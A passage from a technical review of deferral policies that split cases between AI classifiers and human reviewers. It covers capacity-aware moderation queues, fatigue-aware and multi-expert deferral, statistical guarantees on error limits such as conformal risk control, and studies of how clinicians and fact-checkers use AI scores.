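Their rule sends a post for review when βrℓ ≥ Q. Here r is the expected loss per period if nobody reviews the post, ℓ is its lifetime, Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β is a constant that sets how long a queue the system will accept. When a moderator is free, they take a post from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type. Other systems, such as Meta's, rank the queue differently.

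The simulation ran for 500,000 periods with two types of post. Nine moderators were available for 4,000 periods, then only two for the next 1,000, and this pattern repeated. Over each cycle, the moderators could review about 63% of the posts. Lykouris and Weng measured each policy's regret, which is how much its average loss exceeded that of an idealised benchmark with the same staff. Regret stayed close to zero under their rule and was much higher under five policies that ignored the backlog.

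One of those five did adjust to traffic and staffing in every period. It sent moderators as many posts as they could handle on average, and at that load a queue has no stable length. In this simulation, at least, adjusting to staffing did not make up for leaving out the number of posts already waiting.

Scarce reviews also limit what the system can learn, because it receives the true harm of a post only after a person reviews it. In a second simulation, 95% of the posts of one type were harmful, but the system started without this information. A version of the rule that used optimistic estimates of the benefit of review never sent a post of that type to a moderator. Posts of the other type had lifetimes ten times as long and always took priority, so the system never learned to remove the harmful ones. Reserving one place in the queue for a post of an uncertain type solved the problem. Both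 simulations assumed that moderators are always right.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can pass questions to experts, under an objective that penalizes wrong answers, expert reviews and time spent in the queue. They prove that the best policy defers a question when the model's accuracy at that level of confidence is below a cutoff, which depends on the backlog and the time left. Their method learns these accuracies from the experts' answers, so it starts with low estimates in order to defer more at first and collect those answers.

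They tested the method on 50,000 medical questions with a small model, Qwen3-4B. Accounting for the queue did not help when experts answered each deferred question before the next one arrived. When experts were slower and questions piled up, the method had to account for the queue to keep costs close to the lowest achievable. An organisation whose reviewers have plenty of spare time therefore has little reason to accept the inconsistency of moving cutoffs.

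### Reviewers with different skills and workloads

So far every review has come from the same pool, but real reviewers work different hours and are good at different things. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) simulated nine fraud analysts who split the review of suspicious bank account applications with a classifier. Each analyst could take a set number of applications from each batch.

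The method is a form of learned deferral. Its model of the analysts needs only one analyst's decision per past alert, which is usually all that a bank has. Training gives more weight to costlier errors. A solver then assigns the whole batch of alerts at once to get as many correct decisions as possible within everyone's workload limits.

Assigning a batch of alerts together can be much better than assigning them one at a time in order. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more alert. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first alert and 90% on the second, while Ben has 90% and 60%. If the first alert goes to Ana because she is more likely to get it right, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving the first to Ben and the second to Ana raises this to 1.80.

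Alves and colleagues report that their method reduced errors, weighted by severity, by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, where a missed fraud counted as 1 and a false alarm as 0.057, the weighted total was 3.40 per 100 alerts. It was 3.63 when each alert went to the analyst with the best predicted accuracy who still had room, 4.0 with random assignment, and 4.58 with the classifier alone. In one of the six scenarios, the method did no better than random assignment. The experiment fixed the classifier's share at about a tenth of the alerts, so it mainly tested how to divide work among people and gives little evidence about how much to automate.

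This kind of assignment can be unfair to good reviewers. If the hardest cases always go to the best analyst, that analyst's measured accuracy falls, and employers judge people by such measurements. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone random cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide better training data.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general rule for dividing cases between people and models. Each case should go to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that person's or model's own shadow price. With one person and one classifier, the person should get the cases where their advantage over the classifier is largest, even if they are better on every case. If the advantage is the same on every case, assigning cases at random works just as well.

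Nobody knows the shadow prices in advance, so their method estimates them with a running count for each person or model. For someone who should get 10% of cases, the count rises by 0.9 when they get one and falls by 0.1 when they don't, but never goes below zero. The method subtracts a multiple of this count from the person's estimated accuracy, so someone who has recently had too many cases gets another only if their estimated accuracy on it is much higher than the others'. Wu and colleagues report systematic gains over random assignment on tabular, image and text data, but an ordinary deferral band should beat random assignment too. The method also receives the right answer after every decision, including the automatic ones, and a lender or platform often can't get those answers.

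Capacity also depends on how tired people are. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite the case of a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 would be typical. They simulated reviewers who improve briefly as they warm up and then get worse with every case. One reviewer starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. The system tracks how many cases the person has had and learns by trial and error when to defer, while keeping the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit.

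On four sets of images, Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods at the same coverage in every setting. The size of any real benefit is hard to predict, because their simulated reviewers tire along a known kind of curve, don't recover during a session and are equally likely to err on easy and hard images. Still, if accuracy falls during a shift, a manager who sets a quota by counting the last hundred reviews as equal to the first hundred will make the band too wide.

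### Capacity as a choice about risk

Someone chose the limit of 1,500 reviews by approving a budget, though it can look like a fixed fact about the organisation. At the stated cost of 2 per review, the best band would need 3,800 reviews. Stopping at 1,500 saves 4,600 on reviews but allows another 100 missed positives and 60 wrongful actions, which cost 6,200. A finance department can make this choice without discussing cancers, defaults or harmful posts, and the people who set the cutoffs can truthfully say that they made the best use of the staff they had.

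A staff shortage can change the cutoffs in the same way as a decision to care less about errors. Suppose a miss is valued at 50 and a false alarm at 20, and a shortage raises the shadow price of a review from 2 to 5. The review band shrinks from 0.04–0.90 to 0.10–0.75. The cutoffs would be the same if the price stayed at 2 and the organisation valued a miss at 20 and a false alarm at 8. Few hospitals would announce that they care 60% less about missed cancers and false alarms, but a hiring freeze can change their cutoffs by the same amount.

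Some limits are real for a while, since a hospital can't train a radiologist in a month. Until it finds one, ranking cases by the value of a review is better than deferring them at random. The objection is stronger when a temporary limit becomes permanent. Ratigan and colleagues let stakeholders set the maximum number of alarms according to typical resources, which makes sense for comparing classifiers. But if a hospital only compares classifiers under its current limit, it won't learn how many more patients an extra nurse could have helped.

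Wang and Rachev's analysis shows when an organisation has too few reviewers for any choice of cutoffs to work. They set a limit on the expected cost of automatic errors and calculate how many cases must go to reviewers to stay within it, averaged over the classifier's good and bad periods. If reviewers can't handle that many, every policy either breaks the limit or lets the queue grow indefinitely, so the organisation must hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases. For example, if it automatically clears only the cases scored 0.01 and automatically acts only on those scored 0.98, people must review 3,800 of every 10,000 cases. If it has staff to review only 1,500, the backlog grows by 2,300 for every 10,000 cases that arrive.

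## Setting the cutoffs from a limit on errors

An organisation that can't put a price on a missed cancer may still be able to say how many missed cancers are too many. It can set the highest error rate it will accept among automatic decisions, then automate as many cases as that limit allows. Franc and colleagues call this the bounded-improvement model and credit it to Pietraszek (2005). Formally, the goal is to

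maximise φ(c) subject to R(h, c) ≤ λ

Here h is the classifier, c is the rule that decides which cases it keeps, φ is the coverage, R is the selective risk and λ is the limit. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to be right on at least 95% of the cases it keeps.

With two cutoffs, it is usually better to set a separate limit for each. In the 10,000-case table, the system clears 8,000 cases and acts against only 200, so selective risk depends little on errors among the 200. If 50% of those 200 were negative instead of 2%, selective risk would rise only from 2.0% to 3.2%. A maximum false omission rate can set the lower cutoff, and a minimum positive predictive value can set the upper one.

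If the false omission rate must be at most 2% and the positive predictive value at least 95%, the system can clear the cases scored 0.01 and 0.05, of which exactly 2% are positive. Adding those scored 0.20 would raise the false omission rate to 4%. The system can act on the cases scored 0.98, but adding those scored 0.80 would lower the positive predictive value to 87%. The remaining 1,800 cases go to reviewers. In the next table, the upper cutoff stays the same and the limit on the false omission rate changes.

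| Highest false omission rate | Cases cleared | Cases deferred | Positive cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9,000 | 800 | 360 |
| 2% | 8,000 | 1,800 | 160 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 3,800 | 60 |
| Below 1% | 0 | 9,800 | 0 |

The last row shows that a slightly stricter limit can end automatic clearing. Even the lowest-scoring cases are positive 1% of the time, so no cutoff can bring the error rate among cleared cases below 1%. A limit of 1.5% falls between two rows, so the system would clear a random 43% of the cases scored 0.05.

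The limit applies only to the average. The positive rate among cases scored 0.05 is more than twice the 2% limit, and the system can clear them only because 6,000 much safer cases bring the average down. With another 6,000 cases scored 0.01, it could also clear a third of the cases scored 0.20, even though those cases would be no safer than before. A lender that attracted thousands of very safe applicants could approve riskier ones automatically and still report the same default rate. Adding safe cases would not change cutoffs based on costs.

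### From a limit to a guarantee

The table gives true error rates, which no organisation knows. An organisation has only a calibration sample, a set of past cases with known answers. If it picks the loosest cutoff that meets the limit in the sample, it will often pick one that did well by luck.

Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with this by testing an upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. If the system would decide m cases in the sample and get k of them wrong, the bound is the value of b that solves

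Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m, and δ is the highest chance of a false assurance that the organisation will accept, such as 0.05. If the true error rate were b, the probability of a sample with this many errors or fewer would be δ. The cutoff passes if b is below the limit.

Their algorithm then searches for the loosest cutoff that passes. It ranks the sample by confidence and tests a cutoff in the middle, then moves to a looser one after a pass or a stricter one after a failure. Each test halves the remaining range, so a sample of 5,000 takes 13 tests. A cutoff could pass any of these tests by luck, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of tests.

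Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with about 5,000 images for calibration and another 5,000 for testing. The network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to classify them all. With an error limit of 1% and 99.9% confidence, it classified 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The test error stayed below the limit at all six levels they tried, from 1% to 6%.

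### How many cases a guarantee needs

Limits for cancer screening may need to be much stricter than 1%, and the sample then has to be much larger. When the sample contains no misses, the equation for the bound reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ, which gives

m = ln δ / ln(1 − b)

Certifying a false omission rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 cleared cases with no misses. With one miss, the requirement rises to about 4,740 cases, and with two, to about 6,290.

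These are cleared cases only, so if the system clears 60% of cases, the whole sample must contain about 5,000. Someone must also establish the true answer for each cleared case, which in cancer screening can take years of follow-up. Searching for the cutoff in the same sample requires even more cases. With 13 tests, the 5% is split equally among them, and the number of cleared cases needed without a miss rises from 2,995 to about 5,560. An organisation can avoid this increase by choosing one cutoff from older data and testing only that one on fresh cases.

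A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. If it misses 0.05% of the cases it clears, which is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss. At a miss rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A failed test may therefore mean that the sample was too small rather than that the system was unsafe.

*Learn then Test* (2021) provides a general method for certifying any group of settings, such as pairs of cutoffs. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out the steps. For each setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the true risk is at or above the limit by calculating a p-value, which bounds the chance of a result this good if that hypothesis were true. It keeps the settings whose p-values are low enough after a correction for the number of tests.

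The method can use the p-value exp(−2m(α − Q)²) when Q, the observed risk, is below α, the limit. This formula works for any loss between 0 and 1, but it requires far more cases than necessary when errors are rare. With no misses and a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 1.5 million cases instead of 2,995. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that their bound is the tightest possible for a simple count of errors.

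### Guarantees that hold on average

A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past cases to give a model's output a guaranteed error rate. Their rule picks the loosest setting for which

(n/(n + 1)) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases, R is their average loss and B is the largest possible loss. If a missed positive counts as 1 and everything else as 0, this becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. The rule counts the next case as a miss before it arrives. With no misses in the sample, a limit of 0.1% needs only 999 cases.

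This number isn't directly comparable with 2,995, because the rule limits misses as a share of all cases, not just cleared ones. The guarantee also differs in that it averages over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many hospitals each set a cutoff from their own sample, misses would stay within the limit on average, but a particular hospital could exceed it for as long as it kept its cutoff.

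Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the average share of each polyp that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, this share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits went over 10%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method gives a single hospital more protection, because its cutoff breaks the limit only with probability δ.

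Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter setting never increase the loss on any case. Misses as a share of all cases meet this condition, because lowering the lower cutoff can send a missed case to review but can't create a new miss. The false omission rate doesn't, because a lower cutoff can also remove correctly cleared cases from the number of cleared cases it is divided by. If the 100 lowest-scoring exams include one cancer and the next 900 include none, clearing all 1,000 gives a rate of 0.1%, but clearing only the first 100 gives 1%.

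Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail by almost any amount when this condition doesn't hold. One repair is to replace each case's loss with the worst loss it would have at that setting or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with making the same change to the average loss. Changing the average gives a lower risk curve but leaves out the correction for sample size. The case-by-case repair doesn't help with selective risk, because the strictest setting defers every case and gets no credit for correct decisions, so no looser setting can pass under the repaired rule.

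*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead measures how much the result changes when one case is removed from the calibration sample. If it hardly changes, the guarantee nearly holds, and the organisation can tighten its limit slightly to make up the difference. In a test on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy, the estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just under 90% without the adjustment and just over 90% with it. The *Learn then Test* method was much more conservative, so it deferred more images. The adjustment relies on an estimate from resampling the data, and Angelopoulos leaves proving the estimate reliable to future work.

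### What the guarantee leaves out

All these methods assume that the calibration cases are representative of future cases. If positive cases become more common, a classifier can exceed its error limit without getting worse. Suppose the number of positives in the 10,000-case table doubles at every score while the number of negatives stays the same. The system then clears 8,160 cases, of which 320 are positive, so the false omission rate nearly doubles to 3.9%, while the positive predictive value rises to 99%. An organisation therefore has to repeat the calibration when its cases change.

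An average rate within the limit can also hide a much higher rate in a smaller group. If 800 of the 8,000 cleared cases come from one group and include 48 of the 160 missed positives, that group's false omission rate is 6%, while everyone else's is 1.6%. The organisation could set a limit for each group, but certifying that a group making up a tenth of cleared cases meets a 0.1% limit would take about 30,000 cleared cases overall.

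Angelopoulos applies the stability approach to this problem using COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The method adjusts the scores so that they are right on average in each of five overlapping race and sex groups. Its guarantee is looser for rarer groups. Correct averages also don't limit the errors on either side of a cutoff, so each group's false omission rate would still need a separate check.

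Most limits also count every miss equally, whether the tumour is slow-growing or aggressive. Conformal risk control can weight errors by severity, but it needs a large sample when the maximum loss is large. A lender that wants to keep its average loss to £10 per application on loans of up to £50,000 needs at least 4,999 past applications, even if none of them led to a loss. Screening programmes may prefer to limit net missed cancers, which also accounts for cancers that radiologists would have missed.

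A limit on automatic errors doesn't cover errors in the deferral band. A system can meet a very strict limit by deferring nearly every case to reviewers who then make the mistakes. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models the combined accuracy of an AI system and radiologists on mammograms. The model requires the correlation between their scores, and its curves did not match the radiologists' results when this correlation was set to zero. An organisation can't predict the accuracy of the whole process from the accuracy of each part.

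### Conformal triage and SA-ROC

Conformal triage uses a binomial bound to certify both cutoffs. Researchers tested it in 2024 on head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, using a model that was built to detect bleeding but also picks up tumours and other serious abnormalities. They calibrated it on 3,000 of the hospital's exams, aiming for a false omission rate of at most 5% and a positive predictive value of at least 90%. On other exams from the same set, the system deferred 14%. It wrongly flagged 8 exams, or 5% of those it flagged. A single cutoff with the same false omission rate would have wrongly flagged 233, or 45%.

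They also tried the cutoffs on 827 exams that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled with particular care. The positive predictive value met its target, but the false omission rate exceeded its limit. The researchers attribute this to the calibration labels, which came from ordinary radiology reports and probably left out some abnormalities. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of these labels, because clearing an exam with an unrecorded abnormality counts as correct.

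Local calibration still seems better than reusing a rule from one set of patients on another. A neuroradiologist had earlier set thresholds for the same model by hand. Those thresholds had a positive predictive value of 92% on the 827 exams but only 70% on the larger set.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, used limits on errors to compare two commercial products that look for cancer in mammograms, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper's method, SA-ROC, takes a minimum positive predictive value and a maximum false omission rate, then checks every score in a local dataset to find the loosest cutoffs that meet both limits.

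People usually compare such products by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The first product had the higher AUC, 0.928 compared with 0.882 for the second. But when Kim and colleagues allowed no missed cancers, the first product could clear only 16.7% of the exams, while the second could clear 29.0%.

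The order can reverse because the AUC depends on how well a product ranks all the cases, while the result under a limit of zero depends only on how many healthy women score below the lowest-scoring cancer. The first product left fewer exams for review under looser limits, when Kim and colleagues required less than 95% reliability on each side. A hospital should therefore set its limits before it compares products.

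The study had only 1,000 exams, and one low-scoring cancer can determine the result. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the products was 87 to 150 exams, but Kim and colleagues warn that such intervals may not fully capture the instability at extreme scores. SA-ROC also uses observed rates without an upper confidence bound. Even if someone had chosen the second product's cutoff in advance, clearing 290 exams without a missed cancer would show only that the false omission rate was below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The cutoff was instead chosen from the same exams, which makes the evidence weaker. Kim and colleagues suggest that later versions could use conformal risk control.

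Cancer was also present in 40% of these exams, compared with 0.61% of the Norwegian screening exams described earlier. A lower prevalence makes automatic clearing safer but automatic recall much less reliable. If the score distributions for women with and without cancer stayed the same, a group of flagged exams with a positive predictive value of 95% in this study would have a value of about 15% at the Norwegian rate. Kim and colleagues simulated prevalences down to 1%, but they say the simulations can't replace testing on large datasets from several hospitals.

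### What each method leaves implied

SA-ROC lets a hospital fix any two of three quantities: the reliability of clearing, the reliability of flagging, and the share of exams that people review. The third then follows from the data. Franc and colleagues proved that costs, error limits and reviewing capacity all lead to the same kind of threshold rule. Průša and Franc (2024) report in *Constrained Binary Decision Making* that the best rules for the error-limit and coverage problems were worked out 14 years after the problems were first stated.

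Průša and Franc extend the result to problems with two constraints. For example, an organisation might want the classifier to keep most ordinary cases but very few that are unlike its training data. The best rule still applies a single threshold, but to a score that adds a measure of novelty to the expected loss. It is an open question whether the best rule keeps this form with more than two constraints.

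Because the rules have the same form, a limit on errors implies how many reviews avoiding a miss is worth. The 2% limit clears cases scored 0.05 and defers those scored 0.20. With perfect reviewers, this is the best policy if avoiding a miss is worth between 5 and 20 reviews. For the 1% limit, the range is 20 to 100. A board that tightens the limit from 2% to 1% therefore implicitly values each extra positive case found at 20 reviews or more.

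The equivalence assumes that the organisation knows the true probabilities, and the three methods' cutoffs may still diverge as cases change. If more cases become ambiguous, an organisation with fixed costs will send more of them to reviewers and may also make more automatic errors. One with a fixed number of reviews will have to let the extra errors through, while one with a fixed error limit will have to find more reviewers or let the queue grow. The choice of method therefore determines which quantity the organisation states openly and holds steady, leaving the others implied.

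## How well people decide the cases they are sent

Every way of setting the cutoffs relies on an estimate of how reviewers will decide the cases they get. Researchers often take this estimate from old records of what clinicians decided when no machine was involved. They assume that the clinicians would have decided the same way if a machine had deferred the case.

CoDoC, a learned deferral system developed mainly at Google and DeepMind, shows how good the results can look under this assumption. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe it as an addition to an existing diagnostic AI, which does not need retraining. Nature Medicine published a version in 2023. CoDoC uses past cases with an AI score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis to learn at which scores the clinician does better, weighing missed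 disease against false alarms.

Screening data contain few cancers, so many pairs of cutoffs can look equally good. CoDoC learned from 12,169 UK mammogram exams, of which 243 showed cancer. It smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which leaves a single best pair.

In UK breast screening, two readers look at each exam and a third may settle disagreements. On a separate set of exams from 25,856 women, this process found 67.6% of the cancers and correctly passed 96.1% of the women without cancer. When the same readers decided the exams that CoDoC deferred, one setting found 71.0% and correctly passed 95.1%, and another found 68.3% and correctly passed 96.9%. CoDoC also reduced false alarms when used with three of five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. For the other two, no way of deferring by score could have helped significantly.

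The UK figures combine AI scores with decisions readers had made years earlier. Those readers saw every exam, most of them normal, and no machine had flagged any case as uncertain. All of these conditions change once a deferral system is running.

### Harder cases

People also tend to do worse on cases that are difficult for a classifier. In the ovarian ultrasound study, Konuk and colleagues found that doctors made more errors where the AI was less certain, although they still did better than the AI on its least certain cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found a similar drop in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026, first circulated in 2025), in which members of the public checked statements drawn from Wikipedia. Without AI help, they judged 68.9% of all statements correctly, but only about 64% of those that the AI scored between 0.40 and 0.68.

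A reviewer's overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. In the 10,000-case table, the classifier's best guess is right for 72% of the 1,800 cases between 0.10 and 0.90, so reviewers must beat 72% on those cases to reduce errors. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians working alone got about 80% of diagnoses right where an AI was mostly right, and 66% where it was mostly wrong. At 66%, reviewers would make 612 errors in the band, compared with 510 for the classifier. The gap may be smaller in a real band, because the researchers chose the second group of diagnoses for the AI's errors, not because its scores were in the middle of the range.

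Harder cases also take longer. The fact-checkers, who could search the web, spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50% likely to be true. A manager who measures review speed across all cases will probably overestimate how many deferred cases the same people can review.

It is less clear how much fatigue adds to this. The fact-checkers' accuracy hardly changed over 40 statements, but a full shift of difficult cases is much more work. The fatigue-aware algorithms described earlier relied on simulated reviewers.

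### Knowing that the machine has abstained

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether telling people that an AI has abstained changes their decisions. They recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read nine online descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had each contributed, and then chose treatments.

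The clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI score for every condition. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores most likely to mislead them. The researchers chose these scores by hand so that a poor deferral method could not distort the result. They picked 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, and the AI was right on only 10% of those 28. The table shows how clinicians did on these predictions.

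| | No AI | AI score shown | Told that the AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Conditions present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Hiding the bad scores prevented most of the harm to diagnosis. The remaining gap of two percentage points was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the deferral group ran from 54% to 73%, so the study can't show that the clinicians did as well as they would have alone. Missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35% compared with no AI, while the increase in missed diagnoses was not significant.

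A change in the type of error can matter even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose reviewers made diagnostic errors at these rates on the 690 positive and 1,110 negative cases in the band from 0.10 to 0.90. The deferral message would add about 48 misses and prevent about 67 false alarms. Accuracy would rise slightly, but if a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 20, the total cost would rise by about 1,080.

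Jabbour and colleagues suggest several reasons for the extra misses. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, although they had to show they understood it by answering a question correctly. The scores for the patient's other conditions stayed visible and may have drawn attention to those conditions instead. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, and slow, analytical thinking may lead to more diagnostic errors.

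The second reason would not apply to a system that hands over the whole case. Jabbour and colleagues cite an experiment with such a system by Bondi and colleagues (2022), in which people looked for animals in photographs and deferral reduced the harm from wrong AI predictions. The order of the cases might also have affected the results, because the patients without AI always came first.

### More positives among the cases

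About 10% of all cases in the 10,000-case table are positive, compared with 38% of those in the band. Reviewers who know this should need less evidence to call a case positive. If q is the share of positives among the cases they see, they should act when the evidence is more than

((1 − q)/q) × (F/M)

times as likely to come from a positive case as from a negative one. With M = 50 and F = 20, this standard falls from 3.4 for all cases to 0.64 for the band.

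Suppose a reviewer's impressions of positive and negative cases follow two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The next table shows how the same reviewer would decide the 1,800 deferred cases under each standard.

| | Standard for all cases | Standard for the band |
|---|---|---|
| Positives recognised | 65% | 89% |
| Negatives wrongly flagged | 5% | 22% |
| Misses | 242 | 77 |
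| False alarms | 59 | 242 |
| Cost of errors | 13,260 | 8,670 |

The reviewer makes slightly more errors after adjusting, but those errors do about a third less harm in total. So reading a queue with more positives can increase false alarms and still be an improvement. In this example, the adjustment would make things worse only if a false alarm were more than about nine-tenths as harmful as a miss.

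The fact-checking experiment gives some evidence that people use this kind of information. Among statements that the AI scored below 0.40, participants judged 61% correctly without help and 73% when each statement came with the group's average score, 0.24. For statements in the middle group, accuracy stayed at about 64% with the average score of 0.57, probably because that score gives so little indication of which answer is right.

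A lopsided band should therefore benefit more than one centred on 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues considered a system that automatically accepts statements scored above 0.58 and sends the rest to people, who know what mix to expect but don't see the scores. They predicted that people would judge 65.3% of these statements correctly, compared with 61.2% if they decided as they do in the full mix. They did not test this system.

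Moving a cutoff also changes the share of deferred cases that are positive. If the lower cutoff drops from 0.10 to 0.04, that share falls from 38% to 21%. Reviewers who keep their old standard for calling a case positive will then raise too many false alarms, so they should learn the new share when the cutoff changes.

### Reviewers who see the score

A reviewer who sees the classifier's score may follow it too closely, ignore it or misjudge what it adds. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients with and without AI scores, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They then compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

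The AI agreed with the experts more closely than 78% of the participating radiologists did. Seeing its scores did not improve the radiologists' average performance, but seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did. The scores improved decisions when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and worsened them when its prediction was uncertain. Most of the cases in a deferral band have uncertain predictions.

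Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although much of both came from the same X-ray. Giving a score too little weight can waste its value, but of the two mistakes, only counting the same evidence twice can by itself make decisions worse than having no score.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 20%, and the AI's score is 0.40. Treating the score as independent evidence would raise the radiologist's estimate to 60%. But if the AI was responding to the same faint shadow the radiologist had already noticed, the score adds little and the estimate should stay near 20%.

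Fact-checkers benefited from the AI's scores when they had to decide every statement. Their own assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's, so the scores gave them more new information. Unlike the radiologists, they erred mainly by being overconfident in their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

How often people overrule a classifier can change with experience. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

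The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists learned when to trust the AI or that they stopped checking it carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but mortality is a crude measure of how well they decided individual cases. Either way, cutoffs that suit the reviewers in the first month may no longer do so after two years.

### When splitting the work beats sharing it

The fact-checking study turns these findings into a rule for dividing cases. If x is a calibrated score, the AI alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees the score is right. To maximise accuracy, the system should send a case to a person when

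V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

and decide it automatically otherwise. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. If accuracy is the only goal, automatic decisions are worthwhile only because people make mistakes when they use the score. Saving reviewers' time is a separate reason for them.

Agarwal and colleagues first estimated V from 1,501 people, who each checked 30 statements with scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. People beat the AI on statements scored between 0.33 and 0.69. At a score of 0.5 they were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance. The researchers then tried five arrangements on 2,000 new participants. The table compares these arrangements with the AI working alone.

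| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without scores | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with scores | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with three score levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without scores | 74.7% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest with scores | 74.9% |

Splitting the cases beat both full automation and having people decide everything. Showing the score on the deferred cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Similarly, the radiology study concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its scores. If radiologists learned to combine the two sources correctly, many more patients would benefit from a shared decision.

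*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves that if people ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with them. If the overlap is severe, the AI only has to outperform an unaided person for this to happen. If the overlap is moderate, it has to outperform an unaided person by some margin, because its help still makes people more accurate.

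Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026. With web access, it judged 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. The best split would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. Most of those statements have scores near the edges of the band, where people are barely better than the AI. An organisation that pays its reviewers might reasonably decide that such a small gain isn't worth the cost.

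### Setting up the review

Hiding the score seems the better default for cases in the band. Showing it made radiologists worse on uncertain cases and barely helped fact-checkers. There is more reason to show it when a person must decide every case and knows things the AI doesn't. Exaggerating the scores to make people take them more seriously is unlikely to work for long. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that it would raise fact-checkers' accuracy to 74.7% if they took the scores at face value, but only to 73.3% once they learned to correct for the exaggeration. Honest scores gave 73.5% in the same group.

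Whether to tell reviewers why a case was deferred depends on the reason. Reviewers learn little from being told only that the AI abstained, and Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that this may lead to more misses. Telling them what share of deferred cases are positive is more useful, although the evidence for this comes from amateurs checking facts. If the system deferred a case because the image was unlike its training data, saying so could prompt the reviewer to check the scanner.

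Mixing clear cases into the queue could stop reviewers from assuming that every case is suspicious. But to bring the share of positives in the example back to its overall level of about 10%, the organisation would have to add about 5,930 automatically cleared cases to the 1,800 deferred ones, which would more than quadruple the reviewers' work. Reviewers might also return to the stricter standard that misses more positives.

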